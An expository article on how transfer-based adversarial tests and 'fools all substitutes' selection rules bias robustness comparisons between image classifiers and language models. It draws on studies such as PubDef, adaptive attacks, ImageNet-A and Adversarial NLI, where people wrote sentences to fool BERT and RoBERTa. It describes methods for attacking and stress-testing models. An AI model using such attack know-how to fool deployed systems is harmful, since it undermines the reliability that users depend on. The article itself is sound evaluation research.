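Suppose a fourth network, D, has the score $1.1 - d_1 - 3d_2$. The perturbation (1, 0) fools A, B and C but leaves D with a score of 0.1, so D passes a test that contains only this example, while C fails it. But D is less robust than C. The perturbation (1, 1) lowers D's score to −2.9, and if the budget shrinks to 0.8, D is still easy to fool although no perturbation fools C.

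A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) explains that computing it exactly is generally infeasible and that attacks provide only an upper bound. If a network classifies 63% of a set of altered images correctly, its robust accuracy on the source images is at most 63%, and it could be zero. The bound applies only to those source images, so if most of them are fragile, it may be too low for ordinary images.

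PubDef, a defence by Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), comes close to this extreme. They trained networks on adversarial examples made on three or four public models, then tested each network with 264 transfer attacks, which combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, the defended network classified 78.6% of unaltered images correctly and 63.0% under the most effective of the 264 attacks. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture classified 36.2% correctly under its most effective attack. But a white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%.

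Building examples against several networks would not have revealed this weakness. Sitawarin and colleagues also made examples against three groups of four public models. On CIFAR-10, the strongest of these attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy, while the strongest single-model attack left it with 88.6%. An attack that used the target's answers to 1,000 queries was far more effective. It left PubDef with 8.8% accuracy and an adversarially trained network with 67.3%.

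PubDef is unusual because its training targeted transferred examples. Djilani and colleagues compared transfer attacks with white-box attacks on networks trained to withstand white-box attacks. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table shows the share of images on which each attack changed the network's answer. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for measuring white-box robustness. BASES combines ten ordinary substitutes and uses the target's answers to adjust the weight given to each, while Square uses only queries to the target.

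| Target | AutoAttack | Ten transfer attacks, ordinary substitutes | BASES | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 0.9–2.3% | 2.4% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.0–2.9% | 2.8% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9% | 0.9–2.8% | 2.4% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 0.2–1.0% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 0.2–1.1% | 1.3% | 8.7% |

If the networks were tested only with the transfer attacks, all five would seem almost invulnerable, and the difference between ResNet-18 and Swin-L, which is large under AutoAttack, would be about one percentage point. LGV, one of the transfer attacks, changed an undefended ResNet-50's answer on 90.1% of images, compared with 2.9% for the adversarially trained version, so the transfer attacks were not weak in general.

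BASES did better with substitutes that more closely matched the target. With adversarially trained substitutes, its success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, still less than half of AutoAttack's rate.

White-box and transfer tests can also rank networks differently. One system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second for white-box robustness on a public leaderboard, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest this happened because the ordinary substitute networks resembled the system's ordinary component.

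### Attacks fitted to the defence

Even a white-box test can be too easy to pass if the attack doesn't suit the defence. An *adaptive attack* is tailored to a particular defence, using full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks in the original papers. The researchers still circumvented every defence and substantially reduced its reported accuracy, in most cases to that of a baseline model.

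The attacks in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" were usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Each began with gradient-based optimisation of a loss function that rises reliably as the attack gets closer to success, and became more complicated only when this failed. No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A fixed set of images that fooled five other networks is even less adaptive than an automated attack, because its maker chose the images before seeing the defence.

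One of the thirteen was mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a version combined with adversarial training on transferred examples, and this version classified 89% to 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Some of these examples came from the classifier that the defence protected, but the attack had ignored the defence. Mixup inference looked very robust in this test, although Tramèr and colleagues had circumvented it six years earlier.

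### What transfer tests can still reveal

Transfer tests are still useful for a defender who can keep a network's weights secret. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that many attackers can't realistically get white-box access, and that attacks built on public models are the cheapest ones left once a company hides its weights and limits queries. They acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute, or recover the weights if the company distributes the model to users.

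Transfer tests can also expose a defence that merely hides its gradients. K-winners-take-all, also among the thirteen, is one such defence. It keeps only the $k$ largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs survive and make the network's prediction jump. The gradient is then a poor guide to the network's behaviour even a short distance away, so an attack that follows it may fail although adversarial examples exist nearby. An example made on another network avoids this problem because it was made without the defended network's gradients.

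Comparing transferred examples with a white-box attack can reveal that the white-box attack is weak. A white-box attacker could always submit the transferred image, so the best white-box attack within a given perturbation budget must succeed at least as often as transfer does. Suppose a white-box attack leaves a network with 80% accuracy, but transferred examples with the same source images and budget leave it with 50%. The network's robust accuracy on those images is then at most 50%, and the white-box attack has missed many perturbations that work.

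According to *Fluently Lying* (2026), the primary sign of obfuscated gradients is that transferred examples work better than white-box attacks. The paper reports the opposite for an object detector, where white-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred examples had almost none, and takes this as evidence that the detector's gradients were informative.

The check can miss hidden gradients when transferred examples are weak. If they fool a robust network only 1% to 3% of the time, as in most of the results above, they can outperform a white-box attack only if that attack fails almost completely. The check is more sensitive when the substitutes resemble the defended network.

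## How can the selection rule make equally robust models look different?

A transfer test is harder on networks that resemble the substitutes, so it can make equally robust networks look different. Selecting examples that fool the substitutes increases this bias.

### The rate wanted and the rate measured

Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 adversarial examples and wants to know how often they fool each of two networks. The quantity wanted is the success rate over all 1,000. After selection, the researcher measures the success rate only over the examples that fooled the substitutes. Let $T = 1$ when an example fools the network under test, and $S = 1$ when it meets the selection rule. Then

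$$\underbrace{\Pr(T=1 \mid S=1)}_{\text{measured}} \;=\; \underbrace{\Pr(T=1)}_{\text{wanted}} \;+\; \frac{\text{Cov}(T,S)}{\Pr(S=1)}$$

The covariance is positive if the network errs more often on examples that pass the rule than on those that don't, and negative if it errs less often. Two networks are equally robust here if they have the same wanted rate, but their measured rates are the same only if their covariances are also equal. A given covariance changes the measured rate more when fewer examples pass. If only 5% pass, a covariance of 0.02 raises the measured rate by 40 percentage points.

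Two models can have equal totals but different covariances, because they can make the same number of errors on different items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) introduces a method for mapping such differences and illustrates it with two language models that scored 64.97% and 64.85% on the same benchmark, a gap of seven correct answers out of 5,761 questions. A filter that favoured questions the higher-scoring model gets wrong could easily reverse their order.

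### Two families with the same true rate

Suppose the 1,000 examples are of three kinds, and the networks under test come from two model families:

| Number of examples | Chance of fooling a family-1 network | Chance of fooling a family-2 network |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 20% |
| 300 | 20% | 90% |
| 400 | 10% | 10% |
| All 1,000 | 37% | 37% |

The researcher now keeps only the examples that fool every substitute, and all the substitutes belong to family 1. Within each kind of example, the outcomes on different networks are independent.

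| Substitutes an example must fool | Examples kept | Rate on a new family-1 network | Rate on a family-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 370 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 259 | 86% | 23% |
| 3 | about 222 | 89% | 21% |
| 5 | about 177 | 90% | 20% |

With three substitutes, about 219 of the 222 selected examples are of the first kind. The rule has discarded nearly all the examples that work well against family 2, so the selected set is weaker against that family than the unselected set. Each extra family-1 substitute makes the selection look more rigorous but widens the false gap in robustness between the two families.

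Chance explains little of the 68-point gap between the families, since with 222 examples the standard error of each rate is under three points. Making more examples would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. If the three substitutes came from family 2 instead, the same procedure would reverse the ranking.

The amount of distortion depends on how much more two networks' errors overlap than they would by chance, so raw agreement is a poor guide. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of samples by chance. In the example here, two networks would agree on 53% of the images by chance, counting those that fool both and those that fool neither. Two family-1 networks agree on 78%, while networks from different families agree on only 48%. Because agreement between families is slightly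 below chance, selection lowers family 2's rate rather than leaving it unchanged.

Real families may be less sharply divided, but the same pattern could arise wherever some models share errors more than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that language models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models came from the same developer or used the same base architecture.

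### Scoring a substitute on examples chosen for fooling it

If a substitute network appears in the final comparison, the attack's success rate against it is 100%, because the "fools all three" rule keeps only examples that fool every substitute. In the example, the true rate is 37%. A new family-1 network is fooled 89% of the time, so about 52 of the 63 extra points come from weaknesses the substitute shares with its family. The other 11 come from chance variation specific to that substitute.

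Statisticians call this circular analysis or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical conclusions from them.

A looser rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose five networks each err independently on a random half of the examples, and the researcher keeps the examples that fool at least three. These examples fool an outside network 50% of the time but each of the five selecting networks 69% of the time. With 25 selecting networks and a majority rule, the rate for each selecting network falls to 58%.

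Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that this bias always has the same direction. The proof concerns benchmarks that keep questions few models can answer, but it also applies to adversarial examples if being wrong on a question corresponds to being fooled by an image. If an outside network replaces one of the selecting networks, an example can enter or leave the selected set only if the other networks' results put it exactly one vote short of passing. Among those examples, the original network's vote keeps exactly the ones that fool it. Using its vote instead of the outside network's therefore can't lower the rate at which the selected examples fool it.

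Li measured the size of the bias by drawing random panels of models from archived results on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and keeping the tasks that fewer than half of each panel solved. A model's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 percentage points in panels of eight and by 0.39 in panels of 96. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the loss fell from 6.48 points in panels of eight to 1.03 in panels of 64. Most adversarial tests use fewer than eight substitutes and often require success on all of them, so their bias is probably larger.

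A score below chance can be a sign of this problem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered a bank of judicial examination questions by removing those that a language model could answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, that model then got 20.4% of the remaining items right, below chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5% right. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how well the two models guess, but a model that only lacked useful clues would score near chance.

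### Putting a held-out network beside the substitutes

In the two-family example, the attack succeeds 89% of the time on a held-out network from family 1 and 100% of the time on each substitute. A table listing all four networks would make the held-out one look 11 points more robust, although the same recipe produced them all. The difference is due to regression to the mean. An example that fooled three substitutes did so partly because it was strong and partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the fourth network.

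*Regressive research*, an article about experiments on unconscious perception, describes an extreme case. If researchers sorted participants into "aware" and "unaware" groups with a test no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would perform as well as everyone else, and the researchers might conclude that people can do the task unconsciously. Similarly, if fooling the substitutes were pure luck, a held-out network would look much more robust than the substitutes.

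Repeating a test usually doesn't reveal measurement error in a network, because the same weights give the same answer to the same image every time. Li came close to a repeat measurement by using BigCodeBench's two formats, which describe the same tasks in detailed or shorter prompts. Panels of eight models selected tasks using answers to the detailed prompts. Taking part in the selection lowered a model's score by 4.05 points when the score used those same answers, but by only 1.24 points, about two-thirds less, when it used the model's answers to the shorter prompts.

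The effect can be small when the selection rests on more evidence. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) examined a rebuilt image test set whose photographs were chosen partly by how often annotators accepted the label. Held-out annotations suggested that the annotations used for selection overestimated the true acceptance rate by only 2–3%. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) used one group of classifiers to choose the hardest of 40,320 ways to match objects with backgrounds. This pairing lowered the average accuracy of a separate group by 7.4 percentage points on the photographs used to choose it, and by 6.6 points on new ones. The groups tested on the two sets of photographs differed slightly, so regression may not explain all of the 0.8-point difference.

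### Rates squeezed towards 100%

Selection can also hide real differences. Suppose 200 of 1,000 examples fool every network. The other 800 fool network A half the time and network B a quarter of the time, so the true fooling rates are 60% for A and 40% for B. The researcher keeps only the examples that fool all five substitute networks, each as vulnerable as A and erring independently on the 800.

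All 200 universal examples pass, along with about 25 of the others. The selected examples fool A 94% of the time and B 92% of the time. The difference between the networks has shrunk from 20 points to less than three, because most of the remaining examples fool both. Something similar may have happened in the untargeted tests by Liu and colleagues in 2016, where examples that fooled four networks fooled the fifth 94% to 100% of the time, which left little room for differences in robustness to show.

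Rates near any limit cause the same problem. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used language models to filter easy items out of two test sets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the 18 models they tested scored 80% to 90% on one of the full sets. When they filtered with a strong model, scores on both sets fell to about 35% to 45%, just above the 33% expected from guessing. They note that a few more correct answers could then move a model several places in the ranking.

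This effect can occur alongside the family bias. A set chosen with family-1 substitutes may fool every family-1 network nearly 100% of the time, hiding differences in robustness among them while making family 2 look more robust than all of them.

### Source images that every network gets right

The usual practice of admitting only source images that all the compared networks classify correctly also changes what a comparison measures.

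Suppose network A classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, network B classifies 700 correctly, and 680 are common to both. An attack fools each network on 30% of those 680. The photographs that only one network classifies correctly are probably more fragile, so suppose the attack succeeds on half of them. The choice of denominator then decides which network looks better:

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
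|---|---|---|
| Share fooled, of the 680 that both classify correctly | 30% | 30% |
| Share fooled, of those that each classifies correctly | 35% | 31% |
| Share wrong under attack, of all 1,000 | 41% | 51% |

The second measure penalises A for classifying difficult photographs correctly, because the attack can easily make A misclassify them. Using the shared set removes that penalty, but it also leaves out B's extra errors on unaltered photographs. The shared set is reasonable for studying how the attack affects images both networks can handle, but poor for deciding which network would make fewer errors in use.

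The shared set also depends on which other networks are compared. If a third network similar to B is added, the rule removes every photograph that the third network misclassifies. B was probably only narrowly right on those photographs, so the attack's measured success rate against B may fall even though neither A nor B has changed.

The harm comes partly from removing images at only one end of the difficulty range. In one test by Ozbulak and colleagues, PGD examples made on one vision transformer fooled another 67.2% of the time. Leaving out both the easiest and the hardest tenth of the source images hardly changed this rate (66.6%), but it was 80.8% for the easiest quarter alone and 54.4% for the hardest. Requiring every network to classify the source image correctly mainly removes the easiest images to attack, so it tends to lower success rates.

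### When the order survives

If every kind of example is at least as likely to fool one held-out network as another, then so is any mixture of them. Selection can therefore shrink the gap between the two networks' attack success rates but can't reverse it, apart from sampling error. Networks A and B, in the case with 200 universal examples, meet this condition. The two families don't, because each is more vulnerable than the other to one kind of example.

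The models' order also stays the same if the real difference between them is larger than the distortion. Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this on five language-model benchmarks in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They kept the half of the questions on which model families of similar ability differed least, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. They chose the questions using models from half of the owners and scored models from the other half.

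Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all model pairs from different families changed order. But among pairs initially within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random selections of the same size. On the fifth, about a third changed order under both kinds of selection. Zheng and Yang removed questions that divide families, whereas selection with substitutes from one family tends to favour such items, so it could also change the order of models that are further apart.

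### Robust, or merely unlike the substitutes?

A low success rate on selected examples may mean that a network is hard to fool, or only that the examples target weaknesses it doesn't have. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula that shows why the two are hard to separate. For a small perturbation of length ε that follows a substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

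$$\Delta \ell \;\approx\; \varepsilon \, \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_2 \, \cos\theta$$

The middle factor is the size of the target's own gradient, which reflects how vulnerable it is. θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the substitute's, so $\cos\theta$ reflects how alike the two networks are. A white-box attack follows the target's own gradient, which makes the cosine 1. The table gives three invented cases with ε = 1:

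| Target | Gradient size | Cosine | Rise in loss, transferred example | Rise in loss, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, like the substitute | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Vulnerable, unlike the substitute | 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Robust, like the substitute | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The transferred example affects the second and third targets equally, although the second is four times as vulnerable to a direct attack. Demontis and colleagues caution that gradient sizes aren't directly comparable between different learning algorithms, so measuring them wouldn't always answer the question.

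Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, found that adversarial examples can transfer poorly between unlike networks. White-box PGD with a budget of about 16/255 reduced all seven of their ImageNet networks to 0% accuracy, so none of them was robust. Yet examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time and the transformer ViT-B-16 only 23.8% of the time. Examples made on another transformer, ViT-L-16, fooled ResNet-152 40.8% of the time and ViT-B-16 90.9% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues used different photographs for each pair of networks, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

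*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that most convolutional networks, despite their different architectures, were similarly vulnerable to attacks designed for them. If examples made using other networks fool one of these networks much less often than another, a plausible explanation is that it is less similar to the networks used to make the examples.

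The two causes can also occur together. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that adversarial examples transferred weakly in both directions between an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained for robustness. Robust training may explain why the robust network resisted the ordinary network's examples, but robustness can't explain why the ordinary network resisted the robust network's examples.

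## Has selection distorted real comparisons?

Selection has changed the order of models in some real comparisons, but most of the evidence is indirect. Only one of the studies below selected adversarial images by the strict rule "fools all substitutes", and it tested people rather than ranking networks. Three others chose sentences or photographs because one or two models failed on them. This selection is similar, but the items aren't adversarial examples because nobody altered them within a perturbation budget. Comparisons between convolutional networks and vision transformers do use adversarial examples, but researchers usually report results for all of them, not only those that pass a rule, so the bias comes mainly from the choice of substitutes.

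### Filtering with eighteen language models

Phang and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment, using four language test sets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Each of 18 pretrained language models served in turn as the *adversary*, the model used to identify items that are too easy to keep.

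The filter was a modified version of an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the task's training data, and record its internal representation of every item.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these representations, each using a different random part of the training items.
3. Remove every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers label correctly.
4. Remove the easiest training items as well, and repeat from step 2 until too few of them are easy enough to remove.

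The original algorithm filters a dataset before it is split into training and test items. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the classifiers never train on the test items. They trained each of the 18 models separately on the full training data and tested it on every filtered set. The tested version of a model was therefore not the version used for filtering, though both started from the same pretrained weights.

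Stronger adversaries left items that were harder for most models, but on three of the four test sets the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak adversary leaves in the sentences that break those rules, while a strong one gets them right and so removes them.

The models' ranking also depended on the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries changed the ranking greatly, partly because the scores were bunched just above chance. On the multiple-choice sets, models that did well on the full set still tended to do well after filtering, but their exact order varied.

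Phang and colleagues tested whether filtering penalized the adversary, the model used to filter, more than other models. They compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set it had filtered. All but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose. Chance would explain some of the falls, since random changes can only move the top model down. But random changes would move models in the middle up about as often as down, so the absence of any rise is better evidence of bias than the size of the falls.

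The filter also tended to keep items with doubtful labels. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI. Their average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI set, 87.2% after filtering with the weakest model and 73.2% after filtering with the strongest. On SNLI it fell from 88.1% to 73.2% with the strongest model. Some of the models' "errors" on these items may therefore be reasonable answers. This problem is less likely with adversarial images, because a source image that every network classifies correctly probably has the right label, but a large perturbation can still make that label doubtful.

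Phang and colleagues always filtered with one adversary at a time, so they didn't test the effect of requiring several models to fail. Almost all their models were transformers that read a whole text at once, and rankings might change more often among more varied models.

### Sentences written to fool BERT or RoBERTa

A clearer reversal comes from a test set that people wrote. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave paid workers a short passage and one of the three labels used in MNLI, and asked them to write a sentence that fit the label but that a language model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. The test sets contain only sentences that fooled the model and whose labels other people then confirmed.

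The workers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a stronger model, in the second and third. To stop them from exploiting the quirks of a single network, the researchers trained several RoBERTa models from different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary MNLI items and on the three adversarial test sets. "Ordinary data" means the SNLI and MNLI training sets. "All data" adds another dataset and the training items from all three rounds.

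| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT, all data | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet, all data | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa, all data | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

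When trained on ordinary data, RoBERTa did better than BERT on MNLI and on the sentences written against BERT, but worse on both sets written against RoBERTa. BERT scored zero on the sentences written against it only because workers had to fool that same model. RoBERTa's low scores are more informative because the workers in the second and third rounds had to fool different RoBERTa models, which had more training data. The RoBERTa model trained on ordinary data therefore seems to share weaknesses with them.

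BERT's lead of 3.5 points on the 1,000 items of the round 2 test set could be due to chance, but its lead of 6.7 points on the 1,200 items of round 3 is too large for that. Round 3 also drew on more kinds of text, including news and fiction, which may have affected the two models differently.

The pattern was weaker but still visible when the models had trained on all the data. RoBERTa led XLNet by 6.2 points on round 1 but trailed it by 1.8 and 3.9 points on the other two rounds. Its lead over BERT shrank from 16.4 points on round 1 to less than one point on the other two.

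Nie, Williams and colleagues expected the models under attack to score low. RoBERTa did worse than chance even though the workers faced several versions of it, so they conclude that the workers had found weaknesses shared across that model family. They also infer that BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa have different weaknesses. Under these conditions, selection favours one family over another.

They defend the method by arguing that static tests become too easy within a few years, whereas researchers can extend this one by collecting another round against the new best model whenever models catch up. Training on the sentences also helped on a separate test of numerical reasoning, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% when its training included the adversarial rounds. The sentences therefore expose real gaps in what the models had learned, even though they are a poor basis for deciding whether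 RoBERTa is better than XLNet.

Phang and colleagues later ran their models on the same sentences. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored near chance. The largest versions of DeBERTa, a stronger model, did better, and the large RoBERTa model scored well below chance. They caution that the writers had targeted only two of these models, too few for a firm conclusion.

### Photographs that two ResNets got wrong

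ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs, chosen by a method similar to the rule "fools all substitutes" with two substitutes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by downloading photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They showed ten crops of each photograph to two ResNet-50 networks and discarded the photograph if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked clear images by hand.

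Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the two-network filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and the researchers kept 80. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the final images correctly.

These images were chosen because the two filtering networks fail on them. The next table shows how other networks did. On ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, most classifiers score at least 90%.

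| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.2% |
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% |
| DeiT-small (vision transformer) | 19.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% |

A new ResNet-50 did almost as badly as the two used to select the images, but so did AlexNet and DenseNet-121, which have different architectures. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that networks share weaknesses. They defend filtering by arguing that ordinary test images are often too easy. For instance, a network may recognise a cow by the green pasture behind it, and removing images that can be classified by such shortcuts better shows what the network has learned.

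This defence shows why hard images are useful, but it doesn't show that the scores fairly reflect the differences between networks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined that question with 204 networks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the trend bent sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

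The bend occurs at the filtering network's accuracy, so it probably comes from the filter. Taori and colleagues found no such bend in test sets not filtered this way. Filtering thus hid most of the difference between weak networks and exaggerated the difference between strong ones. It did not necessarily change their order, but someone who judged progress by ImageNet-A would have seen almost no progress until networks passed ResNet-50, and a great deal after that.

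Taori and colleagues mention a similar case in language. The makers of SWAG, a test of common sense, also used models to filter its items. The best model scored 59% when the test appeared. Two months later BERT scored 86%, slightly above a human expert's 85%. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for one existing class of models. But BERT did much better than earlier models on many tests, so the jump doesn't show how much of SWAG's difficulty came from the filter.

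ImageNet-A also measures something different from resistance to small perturbations. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.7% on it, slightly less than the ordinary one.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The high scores of the DeiT transformers on ImageNet-A could mean that transformers are more robust, or only that they differ from the ResNets used to select the images. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, after both had been trained to almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs (76.9% and 76.8%). DeiT-S scored nine points higher on ImageNet-A, 9.9 points higher on ImageNet-C, a test with noise, blur and similar damage, and 4.7 points higher on restyled photographs. Since ResNets weren't used to select the images in the last two tests, selection probably doesn't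 explain the whole lead on ImageNet-A. Testing both models on a version of ImageNet-A filtered with DeiT-S would show how much of the lead it explains.

Bai and colleagues tested robustness to adversarial examples with white-box attacks, which use no substitute network and so can't be biased by the choice of one. With a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack reduced ResNet-50 and DeiT-S to 0% accuracy when they had ordinary training. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept 26.4% accuracy and DeiT-S 35.5%. But the two networks also differed in the nonlinear function that each unit applies. When Bai and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the smoother function that transformers use, its accuracy under attack rose to 35.5%, the same as DeiT-S. They argue that earlier studies found transformers more robust because those studies compared networks that differed in size and training.

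White-box attacks defeated every ImageNet network that Mahmood and colleagues tested, but transferred examples can show much larger differences between networks. The next table compares one ResNet with one transformer and shows how much the result depends on the source of the transferred examples. The two BiT networks are convolutional networks that learned from a larger set of images before training on ImageNet.

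| Examples made on | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on ViT-L-16 | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 89.4% | 22.1% | ViT-L-16 |
| BiT-50x1 | 24.7% | 8.4% | ViT-L-16 |
| BiT-152x4 | 15.1% | 7.6% | ViT-L-16 |
| ViT-L-16 for larger images | 28.4% | 43.4% | ResNet-50 |
| ViT-B-16 | 44.0% | 89.1% | ResNet-50 |

The transformer appears more robust when all the substitutes are convolutional and less robust when they are all transformers. Neither ranking matches the white-box result. Mahmood and colleagues applied no "fools all" rule, so the reversal comes from the choice of substitute alone. Keeping only the examples that fool several ResNets would probably increase the transformer's apparent advantage.

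"Convolutional" is also too broad a category to predict transfer. Examples made on one BiT network fooled the other only 25% to 28% of the time, while examples made on either ResNet fooled the smaller BiT network about 55% of the time.

Mahmood and colleagues also showed how low transfer rates can mislead a defender. Examples made on a transformer always fooled the transformer but fooled a BiT network only 26.3% of the time, so a system that picked at random between the two each time it classified an image would seem to withstand about 37% of attacks. The researchers then built an attack using the gradients of both networks, and it succeeded 91.8% of the time, which left the pair with about 8% accuracy. Most images therefore had perturbations that worked against both designs, but attacking the transformer alone had not produced them.

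The same gap appears with newer attacks. In 2025, Yang and colleagues attacked four ResNets together. The resulting examples fooled two other convolutional networks, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, 96.5% and 99.1% of the time, but fooled the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B only 61.8% and 48.7% of the time. The transformers look far more robust when judged by these examples.

Using transformers as substitutes can reduce the gap or reverse it. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that examples made by one attack on a transformer fooled four convolutional networks 73.5% to 84.0% of the time. It also tested Mixer and ResMLP, networks that use neither convolution nor the attention mechanism of transformers. Examples made on transformers fooled these networks significantly more often than examples made on convolutional networks did. Such a network could therefore look robust or fragile in a test,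 depending on whether the researcher used a convolutional network or a transformer as the substitute.

The substitute's training matters too. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained substitutes had an advantage both from convolutional networks to transformers and in the reverse direction. A comparison that used robust convolutional substitutes and ordinary transformers would mix the effects of architecture and training.

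Which of two transformers is harder to fool can also vary between studies. Yang and colleagues found Swin-B harder to fool than ViT-B whether the substitutes were ResNets, VGG networks or DenseNets. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025), an attack with ResNet-18 as the substitute fooled the smaller Swin-T 60.3% of the time and ViT-B only 29.1%. All these substitutes were convolutional, so their family can't explain the difference. It might come from the size of the Swin network, the training of the targets or the attack method.

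In the same test on ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 66.6% of the time against ResNet-101 and 94.3% of the time against DenseNet-121. Success rates differed more between these two convolutional networks than between ResNet-101 and Swin-T. Comparing average success rates for convolutional networks and transformers would hide this variation.

### People and networks

The strict rule does appear in a well-known comparison with people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran an ensemble attack on ten convolutional networks from six architectures. Some of the networks had an added first layer that blurs the outer part of an image, much as the human eye does. The attack changed photographs so that networks would mistake cats for dogs, spiders for snakes, or broccoli for cabbage, in either direction. The perturbation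 budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice.

For the main condition, the researchers kept only images that gave the intended wrong answer on all ten substitute networks. They then tested two held-out networks, a ResNet and an adversarially trained Inception network. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the condition and type of image. Each held-out network had the same architecture as at least one substitute, so these rates are weak evidence about networks of other designs. Even with that similarity, the rates were well below the 100% that selection guaranteed on the substitutes.

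Thirty-eight people then saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that interrupted further processing. They had to choose between the two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount and texture of the noise the same but changed the networks' answers less than 1.5% of the time.

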